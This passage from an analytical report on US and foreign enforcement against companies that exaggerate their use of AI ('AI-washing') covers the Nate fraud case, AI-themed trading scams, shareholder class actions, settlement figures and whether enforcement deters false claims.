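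In autumn 2021 Nate began to complete many orders with bots, simple programs trained on particular websites. This could have helped Saniger's defence, since software was by then doing some of the work, but he had told early investors in a presentation that bots were inferior because they crashed whenever a shop added a new product or changed its design. The SEC quotes the presentation to show that he understood the difference between bots and AI.

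In June 2022, The Information, a technology news site, questioned whether Nate really used AI. Nate then failed to raise another funding round and shut down in January 2023. Investors lost nearly all their money.

### Where the Saniger case stands

The cases against Saniger have moved slowly, partly because he lives in Barcelona. By July 2025 the SEC had not managed to serve him with its complaint, and the criminal case had no filings beyond the indictment (Leiva, Kernisky and Magee, 2025, *SEC and DOJ Warm Up to Enforcement over AI Washing*). Saniger, a dual Spanish and US citizen, later agreed to face the criminal charges without fighting extradition. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain (MLex, 2025, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*).

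The SEC eventually served him in Spain under an international treaty, and the judge in its civil case scheduled a first conference for 26 June 2026. In the criminal case, pretrial motions were due in September and the court set a status conference for 5 November, according to Quinn Emanuel. He faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. The SEC is seeking penalties, the return of his profits and a ban on running a public company.

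The SEC also seems to have been close to its deadline for seeking penalties when it sued on 9 April 2025. It generally has five years to seek them, and the first of the two funds paid on 27 March 2020. Saniger had agreed in February 2025 to pause the time limit for two weeks, which would have moved the deadline for that sale to about 10 April.

Quinn Emanuel calls this the first real test because it is the first case over AI claims to head towards a trial. Companies and advisers in earlier cases settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no judge or jury had to decide how far the law reaches. Roberts pleaded guilty in the Kubient case, so that case didn't test the legal theory either.

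Saniger could argue that he believed in the product, since he had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it. He could also argue that his answer about the 93% to 97% success rate described a model's expected performance, not the orders Nate was then processing. He had asked the investor to look at "the automation piece only" and to assume a user base that represented the whole world.

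Saniger received the message about the "essentially zero" rate 16 months after he gave that answer in February 2020, so the government will need other evidence to prove what he knew at the time, such as the regular updates that engineers allegedly gave him. The message is much stronger evidence about the $34 million round, which closed in the month he received it.

The conditions in his answer are still a weak defence, because the investor had asked how often a human needed to get involved "today", and Saniger allegedly also told investors that the app already worked without people. Believing that a product will eventually work is no defence to a false statement about what it does now.

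A conviction would confirm that a jury can treat a false AI claim as fraud even when the company's accounts are not in dispute. It would give little guidance on phrases such as "AI-powered", because few companies claim an automation rate above 90% when the true one is near zero. An acquittal could also give little guidance if the jury only doubted that prosecutors had proved Saniger's intent. The SEC could still win its case under the lower civil standard of proof.

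### Scams that only borrow the word

Some frauds use AI as a theme but have no real company behind them. These should not be counted as AI-washing, although the SEC uses many of the same laws against them.

In September 2026 the SEC sued two fake trading platforms, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro, which allegedly took $12.5 million and more than $2.5 million from customers, respectively. TSAI Pro's customers thought they were renting AI bots to trade for them. No trading took place on either platform, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026).

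Cryptoaiml's organisers ran WhatsApp groups in which they impersonated real professionals, including the president of the trading firm Citadel Securities. They advertised AI trading signals with "98% accuracy" and showed customers rising balances (Romero, 2026, *Fake signals, frozen accounts*). When people tried to withdraw money, the organisers said the accounts were frozen and demanded more payments to unlock them. More than 300 people lost an average of about $40,000.

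The organisers also filed a short notice with the SEC, under an apparently invented name, and then told customers that the SEC had certified the platform. The SEC does not approve companies that file such notices. Two obscure bodies, AI Investment Education Foundation and AI Financial Education Foundation, also made false statements in forms that investment advisers file with the agency. The SEC won judgments against them in April and June 2026 because neither defended itself, according to the SEC's *AI Investment Education Foundation Ltd* (2026) and *AI Financial Education Foundation Ltd* (2026).

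In May 2026 the SEC also sued Nathan Fuller, a Texas man who allegedly raised about $12.3 million from some 150 investors by promising guaranteed profits and AI trading bots, according to CoinGeek.

These schemes would be much the same if they had promised a "secret formula" instead of AI. They are evidence that fraudsters think the word "AI" persuades investors, but not that investors misprice companies, because there was no company to price. Including them would also distort the AI-washing totals, since Cryptoaiml, TSAI Pro and Fuller together allegedly collected about $27 million, five times what GenesisAI raised.

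### Claims made to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles AI claims that mislead customers. It relies on a general ban on deceptive business practices, so it doesn't have to prove intent or show that securities were sold. In September 2024 it announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The tool scored 53% on general text, little better than chance. A company that makes the same false claim to customers and investors can face both the FTC and the SEC.

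### Who faces charges

The table leaves out the scams and the FTC's cases.

| Company | Type | What was allegedly false | Individuals charged | Criminal charges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphia | Adviser | Its use of AI | – | – |
| Global Predictions | Adviser | Its use of AI | – | – |
| Joonko | Start-up | Customers, revenue and technology | Founder | Yes |
| Kubient | Listed | Product results and accounts | Former chief executive, finance chief and audit committee chair | Former chief executive only: guilty plea; a year and a day in prison |
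| Rimar Capital | Adviser | AI trading and other claims | Chief executive and a board member | – |
| AllHere | Start-up | Revenue and customers | Founder | Yes |
| Presto | Listed | How much its AI did | – | – |
| Nate | Start-up | How much its AI did | Founder | Yes; pleaded not guilty |
| iLearningEngines | Listed | Customers and revenue | Former chief executive and finance chief | Yes |
| GenesisAI | Start-up | Forecasts, valuations and partnerships | Founder | – |

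Five of the ten cases led to criminal charges, against six people in all. In four of those five, the alleged lies included invented customers, revenue or results, which prosecutors can check against contracts and bank records. Nate is the only criminal case in which the false claim about AI was the core of the alleged crime. The four other cases mainly about AI, against the three advisers and Presto, ended in civil settlements.

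None of the three listed companies was large. All three sold AI products, but most of the 246 AI-washing incidents that Li counted were at manufacturers. Manufacturers mention AI in passing, so investors care less about any one sentence about it, and company managers tend to speak too vaguely to be proved wrong. This makes the law hardest to apply to the most common kind of AI talk.

A company's new name is even less likely to support a fraud case. The Nate case is about specific statements to specific investors, while a name such as NewBird AI contains no claim that anyone could check. In its insider-trading case over Long Island Iced Tea's blockchain rebrand, the SEC didn't accuse the defendants of lying to the public about blockchain. A company can legally call itself an AI business based on a plan, if the plan is real and its managers describe it accurately.

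## Has enforcement against AI-washing worked?

Enforcement against AI-washing has punished a few companies and founders but repaid investors very little. Researchers don't yet know whether it has made other companies more truthful, because those who measure what companies say about AI have mostly studied other questions.

Enforcement could succeed by punishing people who made false claims, repaying investors who lost money, discouraging other companies from making such claims, or giving investors better information about what companies do with AI. It can succeed in one of these ways and fail in another. For example, a prison sentence doesn't repay investors, and when an insurer pays a settlement, the people who made the false claims may go unpunished.

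### Small penalties and little repayment

The SEC's settlements with Delphia, Global Predictions, Rimar Capital, Presto and GenesisAI brought in about $760,000 in penalties. Presto, the drive-through software company, paid none. Penalties were about 8% of the money raised in the Rimar case and about 2% in the GenesisAI case. In fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, the SEC obtained $343 million in civil penalties for all kinds of misconduct (SEC, 2026).

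Criminal punishment is much harsher, but the people facing it have mainly been accused of inventing customers or revenue. Companies that mainly exaggerated what their AI could do have been punished lightly so far, though a conviction of Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, would change that.

Investors have recovered even less than the penalty amounts, because civil penalties normally go to the US Treasury unless the SEC sets up a fund for victims. If GenesisAI's entire $109,185 settlement went to its more than 4,000 investors, they would get back at most $27 each on an average investment of about $1,300. The cases over Nate were still pending in autumn 2026.

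The SEC returned about $731 million to more than 250,000 investors in fiscal 2026, an average of roughly $2,900 each. That was nearly three times the previous year's total, but it covers every type of case, so it doesn't show how much went to investors misled by AI claims.

### What shareholders have won in court

Shareholders can also bring securities class actions, in which a few of them sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares while the company was allegedly misleading the market. The consultancy Cornerstone Research and Stanford Law School's Securities Class Action Clearinghouse jointly count these suits. The yearly figures for AI-related suits come from Cornerstone's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026).

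| Year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-related class actions | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

*AI-Washing Liability* (Sneider, 2026) counts 53 suits up to mid-2025. That matches the table, where the five years to 2024 add up to 41, plus the 12 suits Cornerstone Research (2025) counted in the first half of 2025. By mid-2026 the total had reached 72.

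Forecasts based on half a year of filings have been less reliable. Sneider said 2025 was on pace for more than 24 suits, but shareholders filed only four in the second half, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review*. Cornerstone's projection of 30 for 2026 deserves the same caution.

Not every AI-related suit is about AI-washing. Shah, Riper and Nasta (2026), in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, removed seven of the 53 because the complaints contained no specific allegations about AI. In one of these, shareholders accused SoundHound AI of overstating its financial controls and the value of companies it had bought. Adding suits from late 2025 brought the total to 51. Of these, 33 alleged that the company had exaggerated its AI, 18 alleged that it had hidden risks or limitations, and six concerned AI systems that failed.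 Some suits made more than one of these allegations.

Settlement figures depend heavily on which suits are counted. Sneider cites a median of $11.5 million for seven settlements from Orr and Wright's *More buzz than sting* (2025), an analysis by the insurance broker WTW. Shah and colleagues found eight settlements by the end of January 2026, with a median of about $4.1 million.

Multiplying the average settlement by the number of settlements nevertheless gives similar totals, about $269 million for the WTW list and $264 million for the later one. TuSimple, a self-driving truck company, settled for $189 million, which is more than 70% of either total. The medians can differ so much because the lists are short. If seven companies settled for $1 million, $3 million, $5 million, $12 million, $15 million, $39 million and $189 million, the median would be $12 million. If a researcher then decided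 that the $12 million case wasn't about AI and added two settlements of $2 million, the median would fall to $4 million.

The median settlement for all securities class actions is nearly $13 million. Sneider concludes that AI suits settle for about as much as others, while figures from Shah and colleagues suggest about a third as much. Seven or eight AI settlements are too few to show which is right.

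Either way, shareholders recover a small part of what they lost. In the typical class action filed in the first half of 2026, the company's market value had fallen by $581 million around the day the alleged truth came out. A settlement of $11.5 million is about 2% of that, and one of $4.1 million is 0.7%. These percentages understate the recovery somewhat, because unrelated news may have caused part of the fall. But companies and their insurers usually pay the settlements, so current shareholders bear some of the cost of repaying those who sued.

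### How judges read AI claims

Many suits end when a judge rules on the complaint, before either side has presented evidence. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, shareholders must explain why each statement was false and give facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness, usually before they can demand the company's internal documents. Prosecutors can get a company's emails with a warrant, but shareholders often depend on former employees willing to talk.

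Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) examined nine rulings on companies' motions to dismiss AI-related suits filed between the start of 2023 and mid-2025. Judges granted all nine motions "in whole or in part". These rulings did not necessarily end the suits, because a suit can lose some claims and continue with the rest, and judges often let shareholders rewrite a complaint and try again.

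In September 2024, a judge dismissed shareholders' claims that Tesla had exaggerated how well its cars could drive without human intervention. The claims failed because the complaint gave no specific facts from the time to show that the cars could not make a trip without intervention. An anonymous witness had said that Tesla's Autopilot department "absolutely" knew the statements were exaggerations, but the judge found this too vague.

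A claim against GigaCloud, an online marketplace company, survived a motion to dismiss in January 2025. GigaCloud had told investors that it used "complex AI software", but the complaint alleged that it relied on manual calculations and needed 100 IT staff to maintain the system. The judge largely accepted these allegations at that stage because former IT and supply-chain employees supported them. GigaCloud later settled for $2.75 million.

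The two cases differed mostly in how detailed the evidence was. Each judge asked whether the shareholders had described facts that contradicted a particular sentence, and neither had to decide what counts as AI.

A ruling on General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise, depended on exact wording. Cruise had called its cars "fully driverless" while disclosing that remote operators could assist them, and the judge dismissed the claim about that phrase. But the judge let a claim continue over the chief executive's statement that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop", because an investor could reasonably have taken the statement to mean that no human was involved.

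Rebranding is harder to challenge in court. Shareholders sued Innodata, a data company, alleging that it had repeatedly rebranded itself, most recently around AI, without changing its underlying business. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* reported that the court dismissed the case but allowed the shareholders to file a new complaint. The suit also alleged that Innodata lacked the staff and research spending to develop AI, according to DLA Piper's *AI-related securities class action filings are on the rise* (2025). This allegation resembles Li's comparison of AI talk with AI staff, which cannot show that a particular statement is false.

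### Why lawsuits follow falling prices

The number of suits is a poor measure of how often companies exaggerate. Shareholders have to show that the false statement caused their loss, so they normally sue after a sharp fall in the share price.

Suppose 100 listed companies exaggerate their AI every year. In a good year for AI shares, five of them suffer a share-price fall large enough for a law firm to consider suing. In a bad year, 30 do. The number of possible suits rises sixfold even though the companies have behaved no worse. A company that lies while its share price keeps rising is unlikely to face a class action.

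The figures for 2026 fit this explanation. In the typical new class action of any kind, the stock price had fallen 23% around the end of the period at issue, the largest typical fall in 14 years. AI-related suits made up 13% of the main category of filings but 73% of the associated losses in market value. Two of the 15 AI suits accounted for $1.235 trillion of the $1.349 trillion that AI-related companies had lost from their peaks. Bloomberg Law's *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026) quotes Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest describing this as the influence of "a small number of high-impact matters".

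Chance inflates losses measured from a peak, just as it inflated the peak gains Farran found after AI rebrands. Cornerstone also warns that its loss figures do not measure liability or likely damages.

Rising filings could also reflect more exaggeration. Companies have made many more statements about AI since 2022, which gives shareholders more to challenge, and some of those statements must be false. The filing counts can't separate the two causes. A researcher could separate them by comparing companies whose shares fell by similar amounts in different years and checking whether a growing proportion faced suits over AI claims.

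Shareholders have also begun to sue over suspected pump-and-dump schemes in small companies like QMMM. Cornerstone counted ten such suits from November 2025 through June 2026, nine of them against foreign companies. The typical company's share price had fallen 85%.

### Have companies changed what they say?

The cases brought since the SEC's first AI-washing cases in March 2024 can't show whether those first cases deterred false AI claims, because they mostly concern statements made earlier. Saniger gave the allegedly false automation rates in 2020, and GenesisAI's disputed forecasts and valuations date from 2019 to 2022.

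The main studies of how companies talk about AI don't show whether enforcement has worked. Li's data on earnings calls end in mid-2024, only a few months after the first enforcement cases. Karasan followed company filings up to 2025 and found that statements describing actual AI use became more common, but companies were also adopting more AI, which could explain the increase. Wen and Guo studied China.

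The low risk of being sued gives some reason to doubt that enforcement deters AI-washing. Li identified 246 AI-washing incidents at non-technology companies from 2016 to mid-2022, or about 38 a year. According to Sneider, 20 of the 53 AI-related class actions up to mid-2025 were against companies outside the technology industry, or about four a year. The periods differ, and not all of those suits concerned exaggeration, but a non-technology company that exaggerated its use of AI probably had less than a one-in-ten chance of being sued.

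On Li's estimates, heavier AI talk adds about $5 million to the value of a $2 billion company. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of facing a suit. Ten of the 53 class actions had ended in dismissal and seven in settlement, so about 41% of the resolved suits led to a payment. With a typical settlement of $11.5 million, the expected cost is

0.10 × 0.41 × $11.5 million ≈ $470,000

which is less than a tenth of the gain, and insurers would pay part of it. The calculation leaves out legal fees, managers' time and damage to the company's reputation. The $5 million is also a temporary gain on paper. Still, settlements alone don't look large or likely enough to discourage a manager who cares about this quarter's share price.

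A proper test would compare companies that a case should have worried with similar companies that had less reason to worry. For example, the 2024 cases involved investment advisers, who are subject to the SEC's Marketing Rule. Researchers could compare advisers' AI claims with those of financial companies outside the rule, before and after the cases:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

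If unsupported AI claims rise from 40 to 44 per 100 documents at the exposed companies and from 20 to 30 at the others, the effect is 4 − 10 = −6, so the cases prevented about six unsupported claims per 100 documents. A before-and-after comparison would have suggested that enforcement failed, because such claims became more common in both groups.

This calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have risen by the same number of claims. If both would instead have risen by the same percentage, the exposed companies would have reached 60, and the effect would be −16. Data from several years before the cases would help show which assumption is better.

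The starting date also matters. Gensler warned companies about AI-washing in December 2023, so some may have become more careful before the SEC charged anyone. A "before" period that ends in November 2023 avoids this problem but includes only the first year after ChatGPT's release. Researchers could also study the Presto settlement of January 2025, which was a warning to listed companies that claimed AI was replacing workers.

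Studies of enforcement would need to count vague claims separately from checkable ones. If enforcement cases led companies to replace "our system handles 90% of orders" with "our AI-powered system", there would be fewer false statements, but investors would also learn less.

### Guidance without new rules

The SEC has mostly tried to improve investors' information by applying its existing disclosure rules to AI. In June 2024 its corporate finance staff said they would consider whether a company described its own AI risks instead of generic ones, described its current or planned uses of AI, and had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. The guidance created no new obligations, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

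Staff can also question individual companies about their filings. Shah and colleagues report that the staff warned companies not to suggest that their AI was more "autonomous, scalable or mature" than it was. Such questions can lead a company to correct a misleading filing without a lawsuit, and they cost far less than a fraud case.

On 4 December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI and describe how their boards oversee it. It also recommended that, where the effects are important to investors, companies report separately on AI in their internal operations and AI that affects customers. The committee described current disclosure as uneven.

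Definitions of AI, which Gensler had also suggested, would help with the vaguest claims. But a company could define the term accurately and still exaggerate how well its AI works. Requirements for listed companies also would not have applied to Nate, which raised its money privately. The committee can only make recommendations, and the SEC had not adopted its proposal as a rule by the end of October 2026.

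The SEC has brought fewer cases of every kind. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) compares the last three fiscal years.

| Fiscal year | Enforcement actions | Civil penalties | Returned to investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 583 | $2.1 billion | $345 million |
| 2025 | 456 | $7.2 billion ($1.3 billion adjusted) | $262 million |
| 2026 | 348 | $343 million | $731 million |

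The adjusted figure for 2025 leaves out judgments over Robert Allen Stanford's $8 billion Ponzi scheme, which the SEC had been litigating for years. The number of actions fell 40% between 2024 and 2026.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, defends the change. When the SEC published its 2025 results in April 2026, he said it had "put a stop to regulation by enforcement" and moved resources towards fraud, market manipulation and abuses of trust (SEC, 2026). In November he said case counts and financial remedies were important but not the best measures of success. The SEC also argues that fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results, so the 2026 total may partly reflect this delay.

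Hodgkins, a lawyer at Covington, disagrees in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, arguing that the SEC has for decades also enforced rules meant to prevent harm.

The SEC would probably have sued Saniger under either approach, so this disagreement matters most for cases like Presto's, in which a company was careless about a real product. The SEC hasn't abandoned such cases, since its August 2026 case against GenesisAI alleged only negligence. In July, Compliance Week reported that the SEC had created a position for AI and examinations, which Nicodemus (2026), in *By creating a new AI and exams position*, interpreted as a possible sign of stricter enforcement of the Marketing Rule.

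The SEC has since shifted some of its attention to larger companies. On 30 October 2026 David Woodcock, its enforcement director since May, told Reuters that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. Prentice (2026) reported in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* that investors were worried that circular deals had inflated the sector. Woodcock said "enforcement will be present" where companies did not give investors accurate information about important matters.

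In a circular deal, a supplier gives money to its own customer. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and owns a stake in its customer, but has received no cash from outside. Even if all the figures are correct, investors need to know where the customer's money came from to judge whether the sales will continue.

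Woodcock named no companies, and an examination may lead to nothing. But if the largest pricing errors are at real AI companies, as the amounts of money suggest, better disclosure by those companies could matter more than another dozen cases against start-ups. Woodcock's staff are also looking for companies that don't properly disclose their use of AI, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*.

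The SEC is also using AI to find cases. WilmerHale expects the agency's new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics to detect anomalies earlier and review documents faster. The office's name follows the federal government's new practice of calling AI "super intelligence". That practice could make it harder to challenge a company for calling an ordinary AI product "superintelligent", because the company could reply that the government uses the word the same way.

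### Rules in other countries

China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada can all punish false AI claims under general securities law, but they differ in how easily investors can recover money.

China relies heavily on its regulator, which can fine a company up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for misleading disclosures and the people responsible up to 5 million yuan. Its stock exchanges also send companies letters asking them to justify claims about fashionable technologies, sometimes while the shares are still rising. These letters can inform buyers months or years before a court case would. Wen and Guo tested their software on companies that the regulator had already penalised, so China has punished some of these claims. Chinese investors can also automatically join a class action led by an official investor-protection body.

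The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits anyone from spreading information that gives false signals about a share if they knew or should have known that it was false. National regulators must be able to fine companies up to at least €15 million or 15% of yearly turnover for the most serious breaches. Investors must seek compensation under national law, which varies by country.

In the United Kingdom, investors suing over a listed company's ordinary reports must have relied on a statement and must show that a senior manager knew it was untrue or was reckless about it. British law has no general equivalent of the American class action that includes every shareholder who does not opt out, so small investors rarely find it worthwhile to sue. Managers who deliberately mislead the market can face up to ten years in prison. Since January 2026, investors suing over certain forecasts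 in a prospectus have had to show dishonesty or recklessness, where carelessness used to be enough.

Canada's provincial regulators issued guidance on AI in December 2024 that warned companies against AI-washing. In Ontario, shareholders do not have to prove that they relied on a false statement, but they need a judge's permission to sue. Damages from the company are usually capped at 5% of its market value or C$1 million, whichever is greater. The cap is C$100 million for a company worth C$2 billion, far above the typical American AI settlement, but C$1 million for a microcap worth C$20 million, which may be too little to attract a law firm.

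### Would more enforcement silence honest companies?

More enforcement could help honest companies, because investors who can't tell true claims from false ones pay the same for both. Suppose 100 companies claim to have useful AI, half of them truthfully, and investors would pay 10% more for a company that has it. Since they don't know which claims are true, they will pay only 5% more for any of the 100. If enforcement persuades half of the liars to stop, 50 of the remaining 75 claims are true, and the premium rises to about 6.7%.

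But if enforcement deters honest companies as much as dishonest ones, 25 of each will still claim to use AI. The premium will stay at 5%, and 25 companies with useful AI will receive no premium. Enforcement therefore helps only if it discourages false claims more than true ones.

Some evidence suggests that legal risk hasn't stopped American companies from talking about AI. According to Milev and Flores's *AI and Securities Class Action Litigation*, about 76% of S&P 500 companies mentioned AI in their 2025 annual reports, up from 28% in 2021. DLA Piper, a law firm that often defends companies, advised clients that the threat of lawsuits need not stop them from communicating with investors.

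That evidence is weak, because fear of lawsuits could change what companies say without reducing how much they say. For example, a company might add a page of general warnings about AI and remove the one specific forecast useful to investors, and so mention AI more often than before. Karasan's finding that a growing share of AI passages was general or unclear fits this explanation, but it also fits others.

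The worry is strongest for forecasts, because sincere plans often fail and look foolish in hindsight. So far, American judges have treated forecasts fairly leniently. In June 2025, for example, a judge dismissed claims over the electronics company Vicor's statements about an expected AI-related deal, partly because the statements were forward-looking and expressed expectations rather than assurances.

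Policing claims about what a product does today carries much less risk of punishing honest companies. A company knows, or can find out, how many orders its software handled last month. Requiring it to get that number right doesn't stop it from saying it hopes to automate more next year. GenesisAI's revenue forecast, which had no customer commitments behind it, is a less clear case.

Additional shareholder lawsuits would probably discourage honest statements more than additional SEC cases of this kind would. Shareholders usually sue after a share price collapses, which happens to honest companies whose plans fail as well as to dishonest ones, and even a suit that a judge dismisses can be expensive to fight. The SEC can demand internal records before deciding whether to sue, so it can drop a case if they show that managers had good reason to believe what they said.
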